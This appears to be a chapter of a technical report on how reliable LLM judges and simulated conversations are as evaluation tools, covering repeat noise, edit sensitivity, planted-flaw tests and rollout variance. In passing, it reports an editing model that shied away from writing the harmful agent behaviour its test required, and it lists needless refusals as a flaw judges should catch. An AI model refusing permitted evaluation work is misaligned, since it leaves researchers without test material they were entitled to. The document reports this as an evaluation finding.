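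### How repeatable single ratings are

A common measure of repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between readings of the same transcript, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the set. For numerical scores, disagreement can be the squared difference. In the invented table for Mara and Deniz, judge A's two readings differ by one point on two of the five transcripts, so Dₒ is 0.4. Dₑ is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as good agreement.

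Like other reliability measures, alpha depends on how much the transcripts differ. Suppose the five pairs of readings were 7 and 6, 6 and 6, 6 and 6, 6 and 7, and 6 and 6. Two of the pairs still differ by one point, but alpha falls to −0.13.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same texts at a temperature of 0.6. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they read two assistants' conversations with the same user and chose the better one or declared a tie, alpha was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. This second task, from the MT-Bench benchmark, is the closest to rating simulated conversations, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

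Some low values may be due to the texts being rated. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, their self-agreement on fluency was very low. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, point out that the summaries in this dataset are uniformly fluent, and small disagreements lower alpha sharply when the texts differ little in quality.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repeats on fewer texts. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to 29 questions 50 times and scored each answer 50 times, all at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of a question's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eight questions per judge had a flip rate above 20%, and one reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judges could also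 declare a tie.

The flip rate understates how often two readings disagree, because either one can differ from the usual verdict. The flip rates for individual questions imply that two GPT-4o-mini verdicts on the same question would differ at least 18% of the time. But Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers with similar average scores, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Verdicts on less evenly matched answers would probably be more stable.

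The order of the answers also varied between repeats, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than randomness. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% despite being perfectly repeatable. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so sampling probably caused most of the flips. Yagubyan attributes the rest to the provider's computation, but the changing order could also explain them. One question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, which is consistent with a fixed preference for one position.

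The judges often picked a winner even though the scores they gave the two answers barely differed. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise rating exaggerates weak or non-existent differences. This conclusion fits the questions with high flip rates. But where the same answer won almost every time, the judge had a repeatable preference, and scores bunched near the top of the scale may have been too coarse to show it.

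Repeatability was much better in other studies. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), alpha on MT-Bench was between 0.93 and 0.99 for twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models explain at most part of the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B, a close successor to the Llama model that scored 0.27 in *Rating Roulette*, reached 0.95. Settings and instructions probably matter as well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score in all three runs at temperature 0.

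### Averages are steadier than single ratings

Very small figures for the noise between repeated ratings often describe averages. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in maths tutoring. A judge rated each simulated conversation three times for its similarity to the real one, on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the overall score across the three ratings was at most 0.023 points.

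That figure is the variation in a mean over about 450 conversations. If repeated ratings of one conversation had a standard deviation of 0.5 and were independent, the mean would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√450, or 0.024. The study's eleven other conditions all had deviations below 0.015, so the typical noise in a single rating was probably smaller than 0.5 but could still be many times 0.023. The small variation in the mean does support the study's comparison of averages, because adjusting the simulator's internal activations to make it more like a user raised its mean score by 0.12 points, well above the noise in the mean.

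*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also reports an average, the mean error of DeepSeek-V3.2 when it marked 1,151 questions without a model solution. The mean error stayed between 18.5% and 19.7% of the available marks at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The paper concludes that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance here. This holds for the mean error, but some marks can rise and others fall without changing it.

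*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested a judge by having it score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Yet the rank correlation between the responses' mean scores and their intended levels of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) stayed at about 0.88. The test used three widely separated levels, so noise of one point rarely changed the order.

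Even small noise in an average score matters when the models being compared differ by similarly small amounts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were about as small. Adding test items may improve such rankings more than rerunning the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. Accounting for the noise from running the judge only once made at most one more pair of neighbouring models indistinguishable.

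Repeat noise therefore matters to someone deciding from one rating whether Mara should live with Deniz, but a developer comparing two assistants over 450 conversations can largely ignore it.

The table lists the judges in these studies with their release dates. The oldest are almost two and a half years old, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

| Study | Judges | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
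| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (January 2025), Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | Alpha of 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | Average flip rate of 13.6% |
| *Reliability without Validity* | Twelve models, from GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alpha of 0.93 to 0.99 on MT-Bench |
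| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 94% of scores identical in three runs |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini (August 2025) | Means vary by at most 0.023 points |
| *MÖVE* | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Intervals for means 0.009 to 0.021 wide |

### Averaging, voting and using the score probabilities

Averaging several ratings of the same transcript makes the score less noisy. Four independent ratings would cut a standard deviation of 0.60 to 0.30. Averaging works best at a temperature above 0, because at 0 the judge mostly returns the same score again, even if another score was almost as probable.

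Researchers can take a majority vote over repeated verdicts such as "A is better". Yagubyan drew smaller sets of verdicts from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the full majority. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, about three were enough for 90%, and 11 for 95%. But 11 is an average over questions that differ widely. Three verdicts were enough to reach 95% for the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, while even 50 were not enough for the other 15. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes for the majority to favour that answer with 95% probability.

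Haldar and Hockenmaier checked whether voting also brings the judge's ratings closer to human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
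| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting helped all three judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs.

Voting helps only on transcripts where the judge is right more than half the time. If it picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is wrong 92% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) warns that voting does not automatically make a judge more reliable, because the errors in repeated votes are correlated.

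The third remedy, which *TrustJudge* recommends, is to use the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared it with the most probable score, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three smaller models from mid-2024. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84% to 88%.

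Much of the advantage came from ties. GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs, and the average still identified the better answer in 72% of those. These results concern accuracy, but the average should also be more repeatable because it doesn't depend on a random draw.

The method needs the model's probabilities. If they aren't available, repeated sampling can estimate them. *G-Eval* (2023), for example, sampled GPT-4 twenty times per item. If the judge writes its reasoning before the score, the probabilities from one reading capture only the variation that remains after that reasoning. Averaging the expected scores from several readings also captures variation in the reasoning itself. Removing the reasoning avoids the problem and often improved accuracy when the judges gave scores, but the smaller models usually needed it when choosing directly between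 two answers.

### When a cache makes a judge look perfectly consistent

All these measurements assume that the judge reads the transcript again each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand had each judge score the same material three times. The requests went through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the model providers. The gateway stored responses and returned the stored copy whenever the same request came in again. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character and the estimated repeat noise was zero, but this was a result of the stored copies and not a measure of the judges' consistency.

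Anand noticed the problem because each newly generated response has its own identifier, and the repeats had old ones. Logging these identifiers is an easy safeguard for any repeatability study. At a temperature of 1, several sentences of identical reasoning are another warning sign, because random sampling rarely reproduces a whole paragraph. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it stores the model's processing of the input and the model still writes a new answer.

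Even without the cache, the three repeats show only how much scores vary at the one temperature Anand used. Separating the effect of sampling from that of the provider's computation would take repeats at several temperatures, with the same judge and transcripts.

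## How much does a rating move when the transcript changes slightly?

Researchers can measure a judge's sensitivity to an edit by editing a transcript, having the judge rate it again and dividing the change in rating by the size of the edit, as in the points per changed line calculated earlier. Anyone can check this measurement, but it describes only the edits that someone tried. A Lipschitz constant would cover every possible edit, but nobody can compute a useful one for a modern judge.

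### Average, root mean square and maximum

Suppose a researcher writes 100 paraphrases of one transcript, all about equally different from the original. The judge gives 90 of them the original rating and moves by 2 points on the other ten. Three numbers can summarise this:

mean change = (90 · 0 + 10 · 2) / 100 = 0.2

root mean square = √((90 · 0² + 10 · 2²) / 100) = √0.4 = 0.63

maximum = 2

A second judge, which reports its scores to one decimal place, moves by 0.2 points on every paraphrase. Its mean change is the same as the first judge's, 0.2, and its root mean square and maximum changes are also 0.2. The root mean square distinguishes it from the first judge, which is usually steady but occasionally moves a lot, because squaring gives large changes more weight. The maximum also distinguishes them, but it can only grow as the researcher tries more edits, so it is only a lower limit on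 the largest change an edit could cause.

None of the three numbers shows the direction of the changes. If five of the ten changes are upward and five downward, they mostly cancel in an average over many transcripts. If all ten are upward, the paraphrasing style raises ratings by 0.2 points on average, and an assistant that writes in that style will benefit in every conversation. The average change, with its sign, is therefore worth reporting too.

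Some of the movement is noise that appears even when the judge rates the same text twice. If repeated ratings of one text have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent ratings has a variance of 2s². If s is 0.6, about what Yagubyan measured for single answers, two ratings of identical copies differ by a root mean square of 0.85 points. Suppose the ratings before and after an edit differ by a root mean square of 1 point. The edit accounts for only √(1 − 0.72), or 0.53 points, if its effect is independent of the noise. An experiment on edits therefore needs a control in which the judge rates unedited copies again.

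### Which edits should change the rating?

A good judge's rating should change only when an edit changes the meaning of the transcript. Low sensitivity alone is not enough, because a judge that always answers 5 has zero sensitivity by every measure and is useless. Replacing Mara's "That works for me" with "Fine by me" should leave the rating alone. Moving Deniz's trumpet practice from three in the afternoon to nine in the morning should lower it, because Mara sleeps until noon, even though the edit changes only a word or two.

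Researchers need to test both harmless paraphrases and harmful edits. Suppose harmless paraphrases move the rating by a root mean square of 0.63 points. If harmful edits lower it by 3 points on average, the judge's ratings separate the two well, but if they lower it by only 0.7 points, researchers can hardly tell the two apart from a single rating.

An edit can make an answer worse under one rubric but not under another. *RankJudge* includes an example in which two answers about a machine-learning paper make the same factual corrections. One starts with the point the user asked about, while the other starts with a minor technical setting and reaches the point halfway through. The two answers should get the same rating for accuracy, but the second should get a lower rating for clarity. Changes to an answer's length can also matter under one rubric and not another, so before running the test,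 the researcher has to decide how each edit should affect the rating.

### Can measured sensitivity become a guarantee?

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a procedure that turns measured sensitivity into a formal promise. They treat the judge as a function f that takes a whole data set D, such as 500 questions with their answers, and returns a list of scores. A random editor produces a neighbouring data set D′ by changing one item in a way that should not matter, for example by reformatting an answer. The root-mean-square sensitivity is

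Δ* = √( E ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖² )

where E is the average over the editor's random choices. If the judge scores each item separately, only the edited item's score changes, and Δ* is the same root mean square as in the paraphrase example.

The promise concerns M, the judge's scores after the procedure has modified them:

Pr[ ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ] ≤ δ

Here τ is the largest change the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. The procedure has four steps:

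1. The judge rates the original data.
2. The editor produces a sample of edited versions, the judge rates them, and the differences give an estimate of Δ*.
3. The program checks that τ is larger than Δ*√(2/δ). If it isn't, the procedure can't give the promise.
4. The program adds random noise from a normal distribution to every score. The noise can have any standard deviation σ above zero, up to a limit that depends on τ, δ, Δ* and the number of scores, d:

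σ_max = (τ − Δ*√(2/δ)) / √( 2(d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)) )

For the judge with a root mean square change of 0.63 and an accepted failure rate of 5%, τ has to be more than 0.63 × √40, which is 4 points. This guarantee is weak, since no paraphrase in the example moved the rating by more than 2 points. The proof uses only the root mean square of the changes. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a change larger than a is at most Δ*²/a², and this bound has to hold for even the least favourable pattern of changes.

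The theorem holds for any σ between zero and the limit, however small. Without noise, Markov's inequality gives a tolerance of Δ*/√δ, or 2.8 points in the example, which is tighter than 4. Adding noise weakens the guarantee because part of the allowed failure probability δ has to cover it. The original and edited data each receive independent noise, which raises the average squared distance between the two results from Δ*² to Δ*² + 2dσ².

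Feuer and colleagues took the idea of adding noise from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's individual data. Differential privacy needs the noise to stop an observer from working out which of two data sets produced a result. The guarantee about τ and δ limits how far apart two results can be but does not require them to be hard to tell apart, so adding noise does not help to meet it.

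The noise is also very small. For 500 scores, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula limits σ to about 0.014 points per score, even for a judge with no sensitivity.

What makes a small tolerance achievable is an additional step, which the paper calls Lipschitz shrinkage. Before adding noise, the program pulls every score x towards a centre μ:

g(x) = αx + (1 − α)μ

with α between 0 and 1. This multiplies Δ* by α, so the procedure can reach any tolerance if α is small enough. For the example judge, a tolerance of 0.5 with a failure rate of 1% needs an α below 0.056. With a centre of 5, a transcript that scored 8 then gets about 5.17, and one that scored 3 gets about 4.89. A paraphrase that used to move the rating by 2 points now moves it by 0.11, but the gap between the two transcripts has also fallen, from 5 points to 0.28. The harmless edit still moves the rating by 40%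 of the gap. At α = 0, the procedure would produce the judge that always answers 5.

Shrinking the scores therefore reduces a bias in points, but not relative to the differences the ratings are supposed to show. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so any bias in the ranking remains. The paper acknowledges that shrinkage reduces variation in the output, but presents this as a small loss of usefulness in exchange for a guarantee.

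The experiments used four judges, among them GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B, on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the modified scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. A high correlation shows that the procedure changed the ranking little, which is not evidence that it removed bias. In one case, the judge gave a very low score to OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, and the paper interprets such extreme scores as false confidence caused by bias. But a model that small may simply write bad answers, and shrinkage pulls low scores towards the middle whether or not they are deserved.

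Feuer and colleagues estimated one of the two biases in these experiments without making any edits. They regressed the judge's overall score on its scores for individual criteria and took √(1 − R²) as the sensitivity, where R² is the share of the variation in the overall score that the criteria explain. R² ranged from 0.10 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. A low R² is a useful warning that the overall score doesn't follow the rubric, but √(1 − R²) doesn't measure how far a score moves after an edit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

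The guarantee is also narrow, as the paper stresses. It covers one fixed data set and one way of producing edits, plus any unknown bias whose effect is no larger than the measured one. Nobody can check whether an unknown bias meets that last condition. A neighbouring data set differs in only one item, whereas a habit such as writing long bulleted lists affects all 500 of an assistant's answers. If each answer's score moves by s points, the list of scores moves by √500 · s, about 22 times as much as if only one score had moved.

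Δ* is also hard to estimate from a limited sample. If one edit in a hundred moves the rating by 6 points and the rest do nothing, the true Δ* is 0.6. A sample of 20 edits would miss the rare jump 82% of the time and give an estimate of zero. The paper recommends larger samples or a safety margin. Its most useful contribution is the measurement of Δ*, which researchers can report without the noise or the shrinkage.

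### Blank lines, paraphrases and longer answers

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, that generates such edits automatically. Some edits change only the layout, adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. Others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the text without changing its content. The tool also has the judge rate unchanged copies as a control for repeat noise.

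The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. On two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge mostly gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful. On the third, PERSUADE, it scores school essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The layout figures are also averaged over the three layout edits.

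| Version of the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout changed | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | not tested | 48% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout edits harm judging more than paraphrases do, except on FORTRESS, but their results for unchanged copies make this much less certain. The percentages measure agreement with an expected label, so a judge that disagrees with the label from the start scores badly even if the edit has no effect. On the essays, judges matched the label less often for unchanged copies than for any edited version. HarmBench was the only benchmark where agreement was clearly lower than for unchanged copies after layout edits but not after paraphrases. Sensitivity to layout would be troubling because assistants format their answers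 differently, and blank lines have no bearing on quality.

For the essays, the paper also reports the average distance between the judge's score and the expected score. Averaged over the four judges, this distance is 0.83 points for both unchanged copies and layout edits, and 0.95 for paraphrases. Judges matched the expected score exactly more often on paraphrased essays, but their misses were larger on average.

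Ratings from 1 to 6 were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts, at least when only an exact match counted. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. The difference still matters for simulated conversations, where scales often run from 0 to 10.

All these figures come from very few texts. Dev and colleagues started with ten items for each of the three benchmarks, because each extra item requires many more edits, ratings and human checks. In most of the essay tests, a single item changes a judge's result by 10 percentage points. The results are good evidence that judges can react to irrelevant edits, but weak evidence about which edits change ratings most or which judges are most affected.

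### Can judges find a planted fault?

The same tool also tests whether judges change their verdicts when they should. A language model rewrote responses from FORTRESS and HarmBench to reverse the correct verdict. The judges matched the new verdict 63% of the time on HarmBench but only 50% on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance with two possible verdicts. The same judges matched 83% of the labels on unchanged FORTRESS responses. Some rewrites may have failed to reverse the correct verdict, but a second model checked them and human reviewers accepted them, so the judges' errors probably explain at least some of the mismatches.

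The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, is closer to a simulated conversation. It contains transcripts of AI agents responding to multi-step harmful requests. One model planned a series of edits to each transcript, and another made them, keeping later messages consistent with earlier ones. In 16 transcripts, half of the test, the edits made the agent violate the rubric. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of these, mainly because the editing model's safety training meant it tended to avoid writing harmful behaviour.

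GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick gave the right verdict on 87.5% of the transcripts with violations. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, was right on 68.75%. In the other half of the test, where the edits made the agents comply with the rubric, Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama were right on 93.75% and Gemini on 75%. Opus 4.5 therefore tended to miss violations, and Gemini tended to report violations that were not there. But with 16 transcripts, 87.5% and 68.75% are 14 and 11 correct verdicts, and a gap of three could easily be due to chance.

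*RankJudge* reports a larger test of 21 judges on 652 pairs of conversations. In both conversations of a pair, an assistant answers questions about the same document, but one conversation has a single flaw in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, inventing an answer, and forgetting an instruction the user gave at the start. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn, and names the kind of flaw.

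GPT-5.5 wrote the good and flawed conversations separately. If the flawed one were an edited copy of the good one, a judge could find the flaw just by looking for the one place where the texts differ. The good conversation contains the same kind of difficulty, such as a question that the document can't answer, but the assistant handles it correctly. The test therefore measures whether a judge notices a flaw among the ordinary differences between two conversations, as it would have to when comparing two rollouts.

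*RankJudge* places judges and pairs on one Elo scale, the kind of rating used in chess. The fitted chance that a judge with rating R_J gets a pair with difficulty R_P right is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_P − R_J)/400))

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 1959, and the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, has 762. The hardest flaw to judge was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, with a median difficulty of 1525. For a pair of that difficulty, the formula gives Gemini a 92% chance of a fully correct answer and gpt-oss-20b a 1% chance. The easiest flaws were invented answers and needless refusals, with a median difficulty of 849. At that difficulty, the chances are 99.8% for Gemini and 38% for gpt-oss-20b. These figures leave out the easiest pairs, because the benchmark drops every pair on which all judges did equally well.

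In a separate test on 100 of the pairs, each judge scored single conversations from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. If those judges' repeated scores vary by as much as the 0.6 points in the earlier example, noise would often hide a gap that small. Even with hundreds of simulations, a study using such a judge could find hardly any difference between an assistant that contradicts itself and one that doesn't.

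Weak judges also tended to label very different flaws as evasion, or avoiding the question. The weakest judge applied this label to too many pairs, by about 42 percentage points. These judges may detect a flaw without being able to identify it. The researchers also tried four new prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, which missed flaws. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none made the model as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.7 decides too quickly because it can choose how long to think.

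The researchers checked the planted flaws in 120 pairs by hand and found 17 pairs with an ambiguous or wrong label, mostly among the hardest. They removed these and the hardest 5% of the rest. The ranking of judges depends partly on which model writes the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place as a judge and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed, so researchers can avoid most of this problem by not using the same model to write and judge the conversations.

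### When a judge doesn't react to noise

Planting flaws takes careful writing and checking. A cruder test is to damage the input by increasing amounts and see whether the judge's performance drops. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) treats the lack of a drop as the warning sign. A judge that does equally well on clean and badly damaged input may not be using the input much.

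They first measure the judge's accuracy on clean data, then add noise at several levels and repeat each level five times. A straight line fitted to the results shows how accuracy changes with the noise:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (noise level) + random error

The judge passes if the slope β₁ is negative and statistically significant. The noise is dropped words, swapped letters, typing errors and random insertions or deletions in texts, and random amounts added to the numbers in data tables.

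GPT-5 mini passed the test on all four text collections, where it had to identify the sentiment of film reviews, business reviews and financial news. Its fitted accuracy fell by 21 to 42 percentage points from no noise to the highest noise level. On tables, it passed the test for only 49 of 138 tasks that required a category and 5 of 21 that required a number.

The results on tables do not show that the model ignored the data in every task where noise did not measurably lower its accuracy. If a model is only guessing on clean data, noise cannot make it much less accurate, so its accuracy stays level for a different reason than that of a model relying on memorised answers. The prompts also showed at most ten columns of each table, and the noise affected only the numerical ones. A real decline can also be too small for five repetitions to detect. Khomiakov and Frellsen found lower accuracy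 on the tasks where the model had not reacted to noise, with a median of 62% on new, clean data against 69% for the others. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +19 percentage points, so there may be no difference.

Unlike these tasks, a rating of Mara and Deniz has no correct answer, and noise won't necessarily lower a compatibility score, so the test needs adapting. A researcher could take two transcripts that the judge rates 8 and 3, delete a growing share of the lines from both, and check whether the ratings move closer together. With most of the lines gone, the judge has little left to distinguish the two conversations. If the gap is still five points, the judge must be basing its ratings on something else, perhaps the personas. A judge that rates a truncated transcript as highly as the complete one should raise similar doubts.

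### What else the judge sees

A rating can also change when the transcript stays the same but the material around it changes. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) came across a large effect of this kind in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. They had built a user simulator to test AI companions (chatbots that offer emotional support). The simulated user starts with superficial facts and reveals deeper feelings only after the companion has earned its trust, for example by naming the user's emotion accurately. To find out whether real people behave the same way, the researchers analysed 999 conversations between people and an AI companion.

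The judge received each conversation with a list of things the user might reveal, each labeled with its depth and the kind of trust the companion had to earn first. In one reading, the judge classified every companion turn, including whether it earned trust, and noted which items the user revealed. A regression then related the deepest level the user reached, from 0 to 2, to the share of companion turns that earned trust. The coefficient was 0.49, so the regression predicts that the user's deepest disclosure will be about half a level deeper when the companion earns trust at every turn than when it never does.

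The same reading produced both sets of labels, so this is weaker support for the theory than it appears. When a user confesses a painful secret, a judge may treat the confession as evidence that the companion earned the user's trust. If the judge rates how well Deniz listened and how much Mara opened up in a single request, her openness can raise his score in the same way.

Using the same conversations throughout, Liu and colleagues therefore split the task into two requests, one for the companion's turns and one for the user's. The coefficient fell to 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.35). It fell to 0.02 when they used a separate process to rate the whole conversation. They conclude that most of the original association came from the shared measurement method.

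The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the visible labels. The request for the user's turns still showed every item's trust label and left out only the explanation of the rules, while the request for the companion's turns no longer included the list. The split changed both what the judge saw and whether it labelled both speakers together, and either change could have reduced the association. The rating from the separate process differs further because it covers a whole conversation instead of single turns.

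Extra information does not always matter this much. In tests with simulated users, the judge's instructions normally included the tone the companion was supposed to take, such as supportive or hurtful. That information alone could lead the judge to report deeper disclosures for supportive companions. When the judge rated the same conversations again without it, the difference in depth between supportive and hurtful companions changed by at most 0.06 levels. The difference itself was 0.66 levels in Chinese and 0.98 in English for the main simulator.

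## How noisy is a single simulated conversation?

Running a scenario again produces a new conversation, whereas rating a transcript twice or editing a few of its lines leaves the rest unchanged. The rating of a new run can therefore change because the speakers said different things or because the judge rated inconsistently. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *EVA-Bench*, the software company ServiceNow's benchmark of simulated phone calls. On every judge-rated measure, differences between runs of the same scenario added more variance than differences between the judge's repeated ratings of the same conversation.

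### How two rollouts drift apart

One random draw, such as whether Deniz mentions the trumpet early on, can change what both speakers say from then on. *RAG-DIVE* (2026) measured this drift with a language model that questions a chatbot about a set of documents. Across five runs on the same documents, 39% of the opening questions were distinct in meaning, and in 20% of cases all five conversations opened with the same question. By the fifth turn, 99% of the questions were distinct. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated buyer's conversations with a product recommender, repeated 15 times for each of ten prompts. Two repeats shared 39% of their retrieved websites at the first turn, 19% at the second and 8% at the third.

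A trivial difference in wording can decide the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. The agent was responding to output from software tools rather than to a simulated person, but each step built on the earlier ones, as in a conversation. For another agent, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 only delayed the first difference, typically from the 5th token to the 56th.

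Different conversations can still get similar ratings. In *RAG-DIVE*, the average scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 across runs, even though almost all the conversations had diverged by the end.

### How often the verdict changes

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user talk with an assistant for five turns about a contested topic, such as the death penalty or a wealth tax. A judge then decided whether the assistant's last reply agreed with a given claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. The researchers ran 148 of these conversations twice with identical settings, and the verdict was the same in 117 pairs, or 79%. The single-rollout proof assumes that decisions are highly predictable, which is hard to reconcile with verdicts that differed in about one pair out of five.

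When a different model played the user, average agreement was about 73%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself causes more noise than the choice of user simulator or judge. The comparison with the user simulator is fairly weak, because a figure based on 148 pairs has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, as large as the gap between 79% and 73%. The evidence on judges is mixed. Two different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of verdicts, so the least similar judges disagreed about as often as two runs did. But when the researchers slightly reworded a judge's instructions, 92% of its verdicts stayed the same, which suggests that rerunning the conversation matters more than small changes to the judge's prompt.

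Newer models still show this noise. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate users with given personas, ran two GPT-6 models three times on the same tasks. Kappa between runs was 0.46 and 0.47 for chats with a simulated partner, and 0.63 to 0.75 for tasks on websites and in apps, which respond more predictably. If half of all tasks pass, a kappa of 0.46 means that two runs give the same result on 73% of tasks. Average scores typically differed by only 1.1 to 2.3 points between runs, because many individual changes cancelled out.

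### Separating rollout noise from judge noise

If each simulated conversation is rated only once, we can't tell whether differences in score come from the conversations or the judge. Researchers separate the two with nested repeats, running a scenario several times and having the judge rate each conversation several times. Ratings of the same conversation can differ only because of the judge. Average ratings of different conversations differ because of the conversations themselves and any judge noise that remains after averaging.

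Judge A's invented ratings of the five Mara and Deniz rollouts were 7 and 6, 4 and 4, 8 and 8, 5 and 6, and 6 and 6. Two ratings one point apart have a variance of 0.5, and two identical ratings have a variance of 0. The judge variance is the average of these:

judge variance = (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.2

The rollouts' average ratings are 6.5, 4, 8, 5.5 and 6, which have a variance of 2.125. Averaging two readings leaves half of the judge variance in this figure, so we subtract it:

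rollout variance = 2.125 − 0.2/2 = 2.025

Rollouts therefore account for 91% of the total variance of 2.225, and the judge for 9%. With several scenarios, a similar subtraction gives the variance between scenarios.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, made a simpler comparison. Over three complete reruns with new simulated users, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge rated fixed transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Neither kind of noise moved the benchmark's average much. The results don't show whether rollouts are noisier than judges, because a standard deviation from three values is very imprecise, and the true one could be half as large or six times as large.

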